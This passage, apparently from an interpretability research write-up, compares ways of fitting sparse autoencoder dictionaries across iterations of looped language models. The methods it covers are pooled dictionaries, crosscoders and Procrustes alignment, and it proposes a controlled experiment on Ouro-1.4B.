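| A crosscoder that reads all iterations | 537 million | When a property appeared for a particular token |
| Alignment, then one dictionary | 147 million | The turn itself, and content that is new at later iterations |

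A separate dictionary for each iteration should fit best, but separate dictionaries give no common list of features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) made a similar comparison on Pythia-160M's output matrices from different points in training. A dictionary fitted to the final matrix failed on early ones. Separate dictionaries worked but needed many more active features. A dictionary that spanned all the checkpoints was sparse and kept one list of features, but it needed separate encoder and decoder weights for each checkpoint. These results are about training, not looping, but they show the trade-offs researchers can expect.

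A dictionary trained on activations pooled across iterations takes little compute to train and gives a single list of features. However, if the direction for plurality rotates by 60 degrees between iterations 1 and 3, the dictionary may learn a separate feature for each direction. A researcher could then mistake one property for two, each apparently specific to part of the loop. Pairs of features that fire on the same tokens at different iterations would be a sign of this problem.

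Pooling also works less well for loops that settle, as Blayney and colleagues found many do. If a token settles by iteration 10 of 32, more than two-thirds of its states in the pool are near copies, so the autoencoder trains mostly on the settled state and little on the early iterations, where most of the change happens. Sampling fewer settled states would reduce this imbalance.

A crosscoder, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as a way to extract shared features from several layers at once, could treat iterations in the same way:

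f = φ(Σ_t W_e,t h_t + b_e)

ĥ_t = W_d,t f + b_d,t

A crosscoder gives each feature one activation for the whole loop but a separate representation direction at every iteration t. The cosine between a feature's directions at two iterations would measure how far the feature turned, so a crosscoder could help detect a change of basis as well as handle one.

The measurement could mistake two concepts for one whose direction changed. If "boot" at iteration 1 usually leads to "Italy" at iteration 2, the crosscoder might represent both with one feature instead of two. A crosscoder also needs the states from all iterations before it can compute f, so a monitor could not use it to stop the loop partway through.

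Another option is to fit a map from later states to earlier ones, such as a Procrustes rotation, and then apply the original autoencoder to the aligned states. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* does something similar between different language models. Alignment should be easier within a loop because the states are already paired. A rotation needs only about 4 million numbers per added iteration and can be folded into the encoder and decoder weights. Researchers should also report the autoencoder's performance without alignment, because good results after alignment may lead readers to think the feature directions never changed.

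### An analogy from diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are partly analogous to looped networks because they run the same network over many steps to recover masked or otherwise corrupted text. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained autoencoders on four of these models. The models' states changed with the proportion of masked text, so the researchers pooled training states from all masking rates instead of using a single step.

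In one model, MDLM, topic features had completed half of their total change by 2% of the way through denoising, while sentiment features took until 23%. Steering worked better when it was concentrated on the steps where the relevant features were forming. One pooled dictionary was evidently useful across very different steps.

However, a feature's activation can grow without the property itself getting stronger. In the plurality example, if the feature's direction turned from 70 degrees to 60 and then to 0, its activation would go from zero to 1.0 to 2.0, even though the property's strength never changed. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether a dictionary from one step works at another, so their results don't rule this out. The analogy is also loose because a diffusion model's input text changes from step to step, whereas a looped model's stays the same.

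### An experiment that would decide it

Ouro-1.4B would suit a direct test because it has only four iterations and its states don't settle, so successful transfer of an autoencoder between iterations would not be trivial. A researcher could choose one layer in the middle of the block and train three autoencoders with different seeds at each iteration, for twelve in total. Each would run at all four iterations in three conditions: unchanged, with the mean and scale recomputed, and after a Procrustes rotation. The researcher should fit these corrections on separate text.

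All the autoencoders need to be equally sparse. In *From States to Dynamics*, eight autoencoder designs with default settings had from 32.5 to 1,808 active features per state. That much variation would hide most differences between iterations.

The first test measures how much of the state's variance each autoencoder reconstructs, and how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the real state. An autoencoder trained at iteration 2 and run at iteration 4 is compared with one trained at iteration 4. The differences between seeds show how large a gap could arise by chance.

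Reconstruction could stay good even if individual features change what they represent. *From States to Dynamics* labels a feature with a property if the feature predicts that property with at least 95% precision on ten or more positions. A researcher could label features this way at iteration 2 and check their precision at iteration 4. They should also record how many of the tokens with the property each feature still fires on, because precision could stay high for a feature that had almost stopped firing.

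Several controls would make the results easier to interpret:

- Rotate the states from iteration 2 by known angles, such as 30 and 60 degrees, and run the same analysis. This shows whether the test can detect a turn of that size.
- Run each autoencoder at other layers of the same iteration. A comment under Conmy and Nanda's post on steering GPT-2 XL mentions that autoencoders from early layers transfer to some later ones even in ordinary models, so transfer between iterations matters most if it is better than transfer between layers.
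- Analyse separately the features that the input word alone can predict. They may transfer only because the text is the same.
- Remove individual features at the new iteration, with the autoencoder's error added back, and compare the effect with removing an equally large unrelated component.

If an autoencoder trained at iteration 2 works unchanged at iteration 4 about as well as one trained there, and its labels still hold, one dictionary is enough for both iterations. Otherwise, the three conditions distinguish the same causes as in the probe test. If the autoencoder needs only a new mean and scale, that points to drift. If it also needs the rotation, that points to a change of basis. If it fails in all three conditions but a new autoencoder works, that suggests new or re-encoded features.

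Repeating the test on Huginn would require separating settled tokens from unsettled ones, as with probes. This separation matters for a monitor because HRM's steps shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09 on Sudoku puzzles it solved, while its states kept oscillating on puzzles it failed.

The public collection *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts* contains Ouro-1.4B's states on mathematics problems for every iteration up to 20. Its size suggests that it holds at most about 40 million states, probably too few to train good dictionaries but plenty to test them. Applying a dictionary trained at iteration 4 to the later states would show whether its features stop working as Ouro's answers get worse, or whether they still detect the right content that the model can no longer use.
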